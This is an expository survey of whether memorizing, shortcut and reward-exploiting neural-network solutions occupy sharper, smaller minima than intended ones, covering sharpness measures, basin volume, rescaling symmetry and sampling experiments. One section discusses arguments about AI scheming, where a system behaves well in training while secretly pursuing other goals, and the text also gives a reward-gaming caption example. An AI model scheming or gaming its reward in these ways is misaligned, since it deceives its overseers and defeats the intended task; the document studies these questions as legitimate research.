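# Whether memorizing and exploit-like solutions sit in sharper minima than generalizing ones

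## What sharpness and volume measure, and which solutions are compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Many different parameter settings can match the same examples, but they may behave very differently on new ones. Some settings follow the rule the designers wanted, while others memorize individual examples, rely on a coincidence in them, or exploit a mistake in the scoring.

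One explanation of why training usually finds networks that do well on new data is that these networks sit in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces this idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). If memorizing and exploit-like solutions sit in sharp, narrow regions, training might tend to miss them without anyone having to rule them out. Whether they sit in such regions depends on how one measures sharpness and volume, and on which solutions one compares.

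### Training loss and parameter space

The training loss is a number for how badly a network does on its training examples. For a classifier, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, give the standard form:

L(θ) = −(1/m) Σ log p_θ(x, y)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, the sum runs over the m training examples, and p_θ(x, y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y for input x. The loss is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the correct label for every training example.

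Each point in parameter space is one full setting of the network's weights. The space has one dimension per parameter, and the loss forms a surface over it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A solution is a point where the training loss is close to zero or, if the training signal is a reward instead, where the reward is close to its maximum.

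Large networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, so a perfect training score doesn't determine how well they perform on new data. Huang and colleagues trained an image network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 on the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Both classified every training image correctly, but the network scored 92% on unseen images and the linear model scored 49%.

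A single network can also have solutions that fit the same training data but perform very differently on new data. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) fitted networks to five noisy points from a cubic curve. Ordinary training produced a smooth curve, even in a 12-layer network with about 18,000 parameters. By tampering with the training set, they also obtained a curve that fitted the five points but swung wildly. They call solutions with the same small training error good or bad only when their performance on new data differs greatly, such as when one solution classifies handwritten digits with above 95% accuracy and another does no better than random guessing.

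### Four ways to fit the duck pictures

Suppose a team trains a classifier to tell ducks from other animals. By accident, every duck in the training pictures is on water and every other animal is on land. At least three kinds of solution reach zero loss.

The intended rule is the input-output rule that the designers want, and it also holds on new data. In this example, it identifies ducks by the bill and body, so it recognizes a duck asleep on a lawn. A memorizing solution fits some or all of the training pictures individually, for instance by a pixel pattern that occurs in only one photograph, and has no rule for those pictures that works on others. A network may also follow a rule for most pictures and memorize only a few odd ones. A shortcut solution uses a cue that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended rule. Here the cue is water, so the network labels a swimming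 dog a duck and misses the duck on the lawn.

A reward exploit requires a flawed training signal. Suppose the network writes captions, and a program awards a point whenever a caption contains the right animal's name. This is a proxy reward, because it only approximates the correct description that the designers want. A network that writes "duck, dog, cow, horse" under every picture earns every point without doing the task.

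An ordinary test on fresh pictures exposes the memorizing solution, but not the shortcut if the pictures come from the same source, because the ducks in them are swimming too. "Generalizing" can therefore mean doing well on more data of the same kind or doing what the designers intended, and most measurements of sharpness and volume concern the first meaning. "Water means duck" is also a short, regular rule, so evidence that training avoids storing thousands of pictures separately is, by itself, weak evidence about whether it avoids such a rule.

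### Three measures of sharpness

Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when one perturbs the parameters, and flatness is the opposite. Close to a minimum θ, a small displacement δ changes the loss by roughly

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the square table of all second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one of them. A large eigenvalue means that the loss climbs steeply in that direction; a zero means that, to this order of approximation, it does not climb at all.

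The simplest measure is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, the curvature in the steepest direction. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) defines sharpness this way because λ_max determines whether gradient descent with a given step size can settle at a minimum.

Another measure of sharpness is the average rise in loss after adding random noise to all the weights. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives general formulas for this average and for the worst-case rise. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ on each weight, the average rise for small ρ is about (ρ²/2) times the trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.

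Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the minimum. For small ρ it is approximately (ρ²/2) λ_max, so it is determined by λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At larger distances this quadratic approximation breaks down, and λ_max may no longer determine worst-case sharpness.

Average and worst-case sharpness can rank the same two minima in opposite orders. For example, suppose one minimum in a hundred dimensions has one eigenvalue of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.01, while another has a hundred eigenvalues of 1. The first is ten times as sharp in the worst case but only about a ninth as sharp on average, since its eigenvalues add up to 10.99 rather than 100.

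### Local volume

Local volume is the size of the region around a solution in which the loss, or the network's behaviour, stays within a set tolerance. For the loss, *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) writes it as the volume of points in a neighbourhood of the minimum whose loss is at most ε above the loss at the minimum.

If the loss is exactly quadratic, the volume follows in three steps. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i the loss rises by ½λ_i r² at distance r, so it reaches the tolerance ε at r_i = √(2ε/λ_i). The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with these radii. Its volume is the product of the radii times ω_n, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, so

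V = ω_n (2ε)^(n/2) / √(det H)

which is the formula in *Hessian and Basin volume*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the hundred-dimensional example, the minimum with the eigenvalue of 10 has a volume more than 10^98 times that of the other. The steepest direction counts for little here, because ninety-nine wide directions outweigh it.

If any eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is also zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. This can be correct, as in an example from a comment under the LessWrong post, where the loss is x₁² + x₂² in a space of three parameters. Since x₃ has no effect on the loss, the low-loss region is an infinitely long cylinder. But the formula is wrong for the one-dimensional loss w⁴, which has zero curvature at its minimum even though the region with loss below ε is an interval of finite length 2ε^(1/4).

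The Hessians of neural networks usually have zero eigenvalues. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) cites several empirical studies that found a large share of zero or near-zero eigenvalues in the Hessians of deep networks. For linear networks with more than one layer, Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the Hessian at a global minimum always has zero eigenvalues. Unused inputs can also produce them. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that some pixels in a set of digit images are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without effect.

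Researchers deal with this in several ways:

- They keep only the largest eigenvalues in the product, a practice that *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) describes. The result depends on where they cut, and it leaves out the flattest directions, which contribute most to the volume.
- They measure how the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines the learning coefficient as the exponent in this relation: multiplying ε by a factor c multiplies the volume by c to that power, apart from a logarithmic term. With no zero eigenvalues the exponent is n/2. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) works a simple case in which it is half the number of nonzero eigenvalues, but for w⁴ it is ¼, where that rule would give 0.
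- They weight parameter space by the random distribution from which training starts. Scherlis and Belrose do this, which makes every volume finite and lets them read it as the probability of hitting the region by a random draw.

The learning coefficient measures how quickly a solution's volume shrinks as the loss tolerance approaches zero, so two solutions with the same coefficient can still differ in volume at any tolerance that matters in practice.

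Scherlis and Belrose also distinguish volume by loss from volume by behaviour. Volume by behaviour counts only points whose output probabilities stay close to those of the original network on a chosen set of inputs, regardless of the correct labels. A low-loss region around the intended duck rule might contain networks that misclassify ducks on lawns, since those errors don't raise the training loss. A behavioural region excludes such networks if the chosen inputs include ducks on lawns.

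The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at a given kind of solution, and it differs from both kinds of volume. For example, every starting point in a wide valley may lead to a narrow slot at the bottom, even though the slot has a tiny local volume. Wu and colleagues define the basin of attraction correctly but use the Hessian at the minimum as a proxy for its size, which assumes that flatter minima have larger basins of attraction. Huang and colleagues use "basin" to mean the low-loss region itself, and explain that they chose this definition because they could compute it efficiently. A measured difference in local volume is therefore indirect evidence about where training ends.

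### The effect of dimension

Small differences in width become enormous differences in volume when there are many dimensions. If two regions have the same shape and one has a radius 10% smaller in every direction, the ratio of their volumes is 0.9 to the power of the number of parameters. For the network with 269,722 parameters this comes to

0.9^269,722 ≈ 10^(−12,342)

or about 12,300 orders of magnitude. A radius 10% smaller corresponds to a curvature only 23% higher, which would be hard to notice in a plot of the loss. If the difference affects only one direction in a hundred, the gap is still about 123 orders of magnitude. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, put the point as a rule of thumb: a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume, where "twice as flat" has to mean twice as wide.

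This arithmetic makes volume look like a much stronger influence than sharpness, and it also makes volume hard to measure. Huang and colleagues choose random directions from the minimum, record the distance r at which the loss crosses a cutoff, and compute V as ω_n times the average of rⁿ. With n = 269,722, a direction that reaches 1% further than another contributes over 1,100 orders of magnitude more to the average, so the longest distance in the sample almost entirely determines the result. Volume gaps of thousands of orders of magnitude, such as the gap of at least 10,000 that Huang and colleagues report for images of house numbers, can therefore reflect modest differences in width.

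### Rescaling symmetry

A network with two weights and no other parts shows a further difficulty. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its task is to return the input 1 unchanged. The loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a perfect solution, and all of them compute the same function. The Hessian at such a point has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, w₁² + w₂².

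| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | input × 1 | input × 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The network at (10, 0.1) is fifty times as sharp as the one at (1, 1), though both compute the same function. This is an example of rescaling symmetry. Multiplying the weights in one layer by a positive number and dividing those in the next layer by the same number changes raw sharpness but not the function. The symmetry holds in any network with rectifier units, which output positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, because doubling the input of such a unit doubles its output. For networks with one hidden layer of these units, Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. They also prove that, leaving aside networks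 with an all-zero layer, the connected low-loss region around every such minimum has infinite volume, so all these minima are equally flat by unrestricted volume.

Raw sharpness is still meaningful even though rescaling can change it. *Flatness is a False Friend* objects that rescaling changes the gradient too, so the rescaling argument against sharpness would also count against gradient-based training. Training moves through the raw parameters, and Mulayoff and Michaeli show gradient descent starting next to a sharp point in the valley of a two-weight model and moving along the valley until it reaches a flat enough part. But the points along that valley all represent the same function, so sharpness only affects which version of it training reaches. If a memorizing network is sharper than one that follows the intended rule, the cause might only be that the two distribute their scale differently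 between layers.

Normalized measures remove this ambiguity by scaling the perturbation to the size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues study, scales each weight's perturbation by that weight's size. In the example, all four entries of the Hessian become 1 at both (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points. Filter normalization instead scales the perturbation by the size of a whole group of weights. Fan and colleagues prefer it because scaling weight by weight does not perturb a weight of zero, so the loss looks perfectly flat in that direction even if it is not.

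Some dependence on scale remains after normalization. Multiplying the final layer of an accurate classifier by a large number keeps its predicted labels the same but increases its confidence, and both the loss and adaptive sharpness shrink towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also report results with the outputs brought to a common scale. Volume can also depend on scale. Multiplying a layer of n₁ weights by α and dividing the next layer, of n₂ weights, by α multiplies a region's volume by α^(n₁−n₂). Fan and colleagues calculate that in the two-weight example, this scaling does not change the area reachable from the solution along straight lines that stay in the low-loss region, but they leave open whether this holds in larger networks.

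### Own-loss and same-loss comparisons

Even with a well-normalized measure, it matters which two solutions are compared. Suppose a researcher trains one network on the duck pictures with their true labels and another on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so the second network has to memorize them. The researcher measures each network on the loss it was trained to minimize. This is called an own-loss comparison, and it compares points on two different loss surfaces. The shuffled-label network is not a solution on the true-label surface, since it gets many of the pictures wrong. The result describes how labels shape the surface around whatever solution training finds, and in particular whether harder data leads to sharper minima.

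In a same-loss comparison, the researcher takes two networks that both fit the duck pictures with their true labels, one by shape and one by memorizing or by the water cue, and measures both on the same training loss. Only this comparison bears directly on which solution training reaches, because all the solutions a training run could reach lie on one loss surface. An own-loss comparison can support the same conclusion only if we assume that memorizing solutions have about the same geometry whether or not there is a rule to learn.

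Andriushchenko and colleagues explicitly restrict their comparisons to models on the same loss surface. This excludes comparisons between architectures and between datasets with different amounts of label noise. They note that earlier work had included comparisons across noise levels.

Comparing solutions on the same loss takes more effort, because ordinary training rarely produces one that generalizes poorly. Huang and colleagues construct a "poisoned" solution by training a network to fit the training set while getting a second set of examples wrong. They then compare it with a normally trained network on the ordinary training loss. Fan and colleagues also make the comparison in another direction. They compare networks trained on a large dataset with networks trained on only a small part of it, measuring both on the loss of that small part. In this comparison, the network that generalizes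 poorly is often the flatter one.

Even a clean comparison at the same loss covers only individual solutions, but the outcome of training depends on whole classes of solutions. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can together have more volume than a few large ones. If there are vastly more ways to memorize the duck pictures than to recognize a duck by its shape, the memorizing solutions could together fill more of the low-loss space even if each one occupies a tiny region.

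## The argument that sharpness keeps training away from loopholes

If solutions that follow the intended rule fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space, and training lands in that part roughly at random, training will usually find one of them. Solutions that memorize, follow a stray cue or exploit a flaw in the reward would still exist, but training would rarely reach them. Designers would not have to find and close every loophole in advance.

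Several authors hold parts of this argument, but none of the works discussed below draws the whole inference from sharpness to loopholes in general. The following version is a reconstruction with four premises:

1. On the same training loss, unwanted solutions are sharper than the intended one and fill less volume.
2. Training lands in regions of low loss roughly in proportion to their volume.
3. The difference in volume is large enough to decide the outcome.
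4. All of this holds for the kinds of loophole that matter, including shortcuts and reward exploits.

If training does sample by volume, the chance of ending at an unwanted solution is

P(unwanted) = V_unwanted / (V_intended + V_unwanted)

where each V is the total volume of all solutions of that kind. An intended class with a million times the volume of the unwanted class brings the chance down to about one in a million. In a large network, small differences in width can produce volume ratios far bigger than that, so a consistent difference in width would easily be large enough. The same arithmetic makes the unwanted solution nearly certain wherever it is the one with slightly more room.

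### What systematic protection would require

Protection is systematic if designers can rely on it without checking each loophole. For sharpness to provide this, the intended solutions would need more total volume than the unwanted ones on the same training loss, and training would have to favour the solutions with more volume. Both conditions would have to hold for ordinary architectures and training methods, including when a loophole is simple or earns more reward than the intended behaviour.

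One well-chosen case cannot establish that sharpness keeps training away from loopholes. Suppose a researcher builds a network that memorizes the duck pictures and finds that it occupies a much smaller region than a network that recognizes ducks by shape. The result doesn't carry over to a network that uses the water cue, because using the cue is far simpler than storing every picture. The researcher also had to build the memorizing network by a special procedure, which may itself have made it sharp, whereas the loopholes that matter most are the ones ordinary training finds.

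Protection that usually works against a single loophole can also fail when there are many. If a training signal has 50 loopholes and sharpness keeps training away from each with an independent probability of 95%, the chance that training avoids all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

### Who holds which parts

The claims about volume come from research on why networks generalize. Huang and colleagues trained an image network with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free methods, and found that it generalized far better than a linear model with every method. They attributed this largely to the geometry of the loss function rather than to the optimizer alone. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) developed this into the volume hypothesis that training finds generalizing solutions mainly because they fill more of the low-loss space.

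Scherlis and Belrose give an exact statement of what sampling by volume would mean. In their strong version, training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior distribution:

p(θ) ∝ ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ))

Here ρ is the prior, a distribution over parameters related to how training starts, and L is the loss summed over the training examples. Two regions with equal loss differ in probability only by their volume, weighted by ρ. Because the loss enters through an exponential, a better fit to the training signal can outweigh a large disadvantage in volume, so a reward exploit that scores higher than the intended behaviour could be more probable even if its region is smaller. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more realistic, in which the proportionality holds between whole low-loss regions but not within each one.

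Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, come closest to extending the idea to loopholes. They criticize an argument from AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. The argument is that many different goals would lead a system to scheme and still earn high reward, while good behaviour for the right reasons requires fairly specific goals, so training will probably produce a schemer.

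Belrose and Pope reply that parallel reasoning leads to a false conclusion about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly every function that fits the 992 problems gives wrong answers on the rest. Trained networks generalize anyway, which shows that training does not sample evenly from the functions that fit. Belrose and Pope conclude that "Deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want."

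The addition example doesn't fully support this conclusion. The regular pattern in addition data is also the one people want, so the example can't separate a bias towards regular patterns from a bias towards intended ones. Belrose and Pope's specific reasons for doubting scheming don't involve sharpness either. For instance, they argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues.

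Several commenters under the essay take up this gap. One accepts the criticism of counting but points out that the simplest generalization need not be the one people want. Commenters also discuss a network that Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the level, and the network learned the simple rule "go right" instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

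Another commenter argues that even after weighting solutions by any reasonable guess at what networks favour, the unwanted generalizations vastly outnumber the wanted ones. The reply is that this argument would also rule out image classifiers and language assistants, which work. Neither side offers a measurement. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post, explains that a counting argument shows the more numerous outcome is likelier only if there is no strong reason to expect the other. A large volume for the intended rule would be such a reason, but that volume would have to be shown.

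### Sampling networks at random

In small networks, researchers can test directly whether training behaves like sampling by volume. Chiang and colleagues use a procedure called guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random and keeps only the networks that classify every training example correctly. The kept networks fall into each region exactly in proportion to its volume. If training sampled by volume, trained networks would do about as well on new data as the kept ones.

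Chiang and colleagues guessed weights for LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 parameters, by drawing them uniformly between −1 and 1. The networks had to separate two classes of images, either handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or objects from CIFAR-10, using 2 to 32 training examples. A network this large can classify every training example correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. But the guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

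This match holds only between networks with similar training loss after their weights are rescaled to a common size. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does much better when networks aren't grouped by loss, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher loss. They also tested other gradient-free methods on larger training sets, but say those results don't directly support the volume hypothesis. These methods search near the best solution found so far, so they don't sample by volume.

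Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match to the way Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD. Initial weights between −1 and 1 are large and produce large outputs. Once the network classifies every example correctly, its loss is very low and its gradients are tiny, so training nearly stops with the decision boundary still close to the examples. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because scaling a whole layer leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

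Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and produced another 2,000 with guess-and-check, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard starting scale, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same. They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly, and this improved almost all of them. They conclude that the solutions SGD finds generalize better than most and occupy only a small part of the zero-error space.

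Peleg and Hein found that wider networks trained by SGD placed the decision boundary further from the examples and generalized better, while guess-and-check gained almost nothing from width. Extra depth made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference. In this experiment, SGD clearly did not sample solutions in proportion to their volume, and this difference helped it generalize. That counts against volume as the explanation, but leaves open whether training avoids bad solutions for some other reason.

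The theoretical effects of width and depth on generalization remain unsettled. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified network model that multiplies several weight matrices together. They prove that guess-and-check generalizes worse as width grows, and in this case worse than gradient descent. They also prove that it generalizes better as depth grows, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in small image networks.

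### Larger training sets

Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. A function that assigns two labels at random fits 16 examples with probability 1 in 65,536 and 32 examples with probability 1 in about 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 600 examples, the probability is 10^−600. Random networks can fit the examples more often than this, but still too rarely for the method to be usable, so researchers estimate the volumes indirectly.

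*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) gives one such estimate for a small network that learns to separate points on a spiral. Entropy here means the logarithm of volume. Among settings with zero training error, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, found a similar pattern across several tasks. An earlier version describes networks with up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the settings with the most volume generally did better on new data than the solutions SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that it disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough.

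These results support the claim that generalizing solutions take up more volume. They give less support to the claim that training samples solutions by volume, because a method that did so would match the typical solution. Peleg and Hein found that SGD did better than the typical solution, while Yang and colleagues generally found that it did worse.

Some of the same researchers saw a more extreme shortfall in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. Generalizing solutions have more volume in these networks too, but training first gets trapped in solutions that don't generalize. The researchers removed the delay with an optimizer built from a volume-estimation method. Training can therefore end up in a bad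 solution, at least for a time, even if that solution has a small volume.

### The experiment of Pakman and colleagues

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflicting results, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used many more. They tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples, split evenly across ten classes, from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

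The networks are binary, meaning that every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N weights therefore has 2^N possible settings, and the volume of a kind of solution is the number of settings that produce it. The base network has 75,958 weights across one convolutional layer, which detects local image patterns, and two fully connected layers. The deeper network adds a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units instead of 64.

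The researchers estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Counting them all is impossible, and a plain random walk would almost never visit the rare combinations. The Wang–Landau method, which comes from statistical physics, solves this by using its own running estimate of g to steer the walk:

1. Start with g equal to 1 for every combination of A and Q, and with a factor f of about 2.718.
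2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), so that the walk favours combinations with a low estimated count.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by f, which makes another visit less likely.
5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue until f is very close to 1.

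If one combination has a thousand times as many settings as another, the walk visits both equally often only when its estimates for them also differ by a factor of about a thousand. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The walks covered only training accuracies within five examples of perfect and a window of test accuracy about ten percentage points wide around the peak. The longest run took 645 hours.

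The number of weight settings with perfect training accuracy peaks at one test accuracy and falls steeply on either side. A random draw from these settings would almost certainly land near the peak, so Pakman and colleagues use the test accuracy at the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. They compare it with the accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set (GD) and of SGD, both using a method that trains networks with binary weights. The table gives the test accuracies in percent.

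| Dataset and examples | Network | Random sampling | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 ± 3.5 | 55.9 ± 5.3 |
| | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 ± 4.2 | 46.2 ± 10.1 |
| | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 ± 3.8 | 58.0 ± 7.8 |
| MNIST, 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 ± 0.8 | 78.3 ± 8.0 |
| | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 ± 5.8 | 77.0 ± 5.1 |
| | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 ± 0.9 | 83.6 ± 2.9 |
| MNIST, 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 ± 0.5 | 81.7 ± 4.1 |
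| | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 ± 4.3 | 80.0 ± 5.3 |
| | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 ± 0.5 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | Base | 31.7 | 58.8 ± 3.1 | 56.3 ± 2.7 |
| | Deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 ± 4.2 | 49.9 ± 3.9 |
| | Wider | 33.4 | 61.2 ± 1.2 | 59.0 ± 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | Base | 62.1 | 76.5 ± 1.6 | 69.4 ± 5.6 |
| | Deeper | 61.5 | 72.8 ± 1.1 | 67.6 ± 6.6 |
| | Wider | 62.0 | 77.5 ± 0.9 | 76.9 ± 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | Base | 67.3 | 76.4 ± 4.0 | 75.7 ± 2.5 |
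| | Deeper | 65.6 | 71.0 ± 5.2 | 72.4 ± 3.7 |
| | Wider | 68.1 | 79.6 ± 0.4 | 79.8 ± 0.5 |

Gradient-based training did better than random sampling in every row. Its lead was 16.7 to 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples and 5.4 to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's own bias dominates when data is scarce, and that volume matters more as data grows. They present this as a way to reconcile the earlier studies.

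The trend is clearest between 30 and 300 examples, where the lead shrinks in all twelve comparisons. Between 300 and 600, it shrinks in eight and grows in four. The lead may also shrink partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the base network found by random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as the GD network with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

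A smaller gap in accuracy also doesn't show that training has come closer to sampling by volume. Pakman and colleagues find that the peak narrows as the training set grows, so a solution ten points above the peak with 600 examples could be as rare as one much further from it with 30. The experiment shows that typical solutions improve with more data, but it doesn't show whether training picks typical solutions.

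Pakman and colleagues note that their small binary networks differ from typical networks, whose weights vary continuously. Weights limited to +1 and −1 cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so these networks have no curvature to measure, and the experiment tests only volume, not sharpness.

Training could still avoid sharp solutions even if it doesn't sample them by volume. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer "Flatter" Solutions* describes research that attributes the preference to instabilities during training. In the basic mechanism, a gradient step of size η along a direction with curvature λ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows whenever λ is greater than 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20. This excludes solutions above the limit but doesn't favor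 the flattest of the rest. Because of rescaling symmetry, a function that is too sharp in one parameter setting may also have another setting where training can settle.

### Volume as a consequence of simplicity

Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis as the claim that, among all parameter settings with zero training error, those with low error on new data take up a large part of the total volume. They contrast this with the definitions of Scherlis and Belrose and of Fan and colleagues, which concern the volume of low-training-loss basins. The two measures can give different results, because many small memorizing regions can together take up more volume than a few large intended ones.

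Pakman and colleagues also call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the data used to test it. For example, a network that recognizes ducks by the water around them does well on ducks on water but fails on ducks on lawns.

The argument starts from simplicity bias: network architectures tend to represent simple functions with far more parameter settings than complicated ones. Suppose one random network in a million computes the true rule. Guess-and-check, which draws random networks until one fits the training data, will then usually stop within a few million draws, because the true rule always fits. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 100 million chance of fitting 175 random examples, so a million draws have only about a 1% chance of including such a network that fits them all.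 If the true rule were much rarer, the search would take longer and bad networks would have more chances to pass first. Generalizing solutions therefore make up most of the parameter settings that fit the training data, because the true rule is simple enough to be common.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, also attribute the effect to the architecture. They could reproduce the results of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. They write that bad low-loss solutions exist, but that random sampling is unlikely to find them.

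Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D, with bounded weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely approximates the function behind the labels, the probability of an error on a new input is, with high probability, at most about

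wdWD / n

up to logarithmic terms and constants. The number of weights in the large network grows roughly as W²D, so a wide network can need far fewer examples than it has weights. The proof shows that the large network can imitate the small one in so many ways that these imitations outweigh the poorly generalizing solutions. A similar bound holds when some labels are wrong. If a fixed fraction ε of them is wrong, the error bound becomes about Wε, which guarantees nothing once the width reaches 1/ε.

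The theorem applies to any small network that matches the labels, including one that uses a loophole. A small network that detects water fits the duck pictures as well as one that recognizes ducks by shape, and a large network can reproduce either one in a vast number of ways. Madhow and Wang measure errors on new inputs from the same source as the training data, where the two rules agree, so their bound doesn't determine which rule a random draw will follow. If detecting water takes a smaller network than recognizing a duck, the shortcut may even have more volume.

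Chiang and colleagues raise a similar possibility about adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. They compare two decision boundaries, one with over 10,000 times the volume of the other, and ask whether this volume bias could explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool.

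## Networks trained on random labels

The simplest way to obtain a memorizing solution is to train a network on random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training image with one drawn at random. Nothing in an image then predicts its label, so a network that fits the labels has to memorize them. Other researchers have since measured whether these networks sit in sharper minima than networks trained on the true labels.

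### Fitting labels that follow no rule

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, using the same optimizer and settings. The table gives accuracies in percent for training without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Network | Weights | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
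|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

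The experiment isolates memorization by changing only the labels and keeping the same images, network and training method. Any systematic difference between the two trained networks must therefore come from whether the labels follow a rule.

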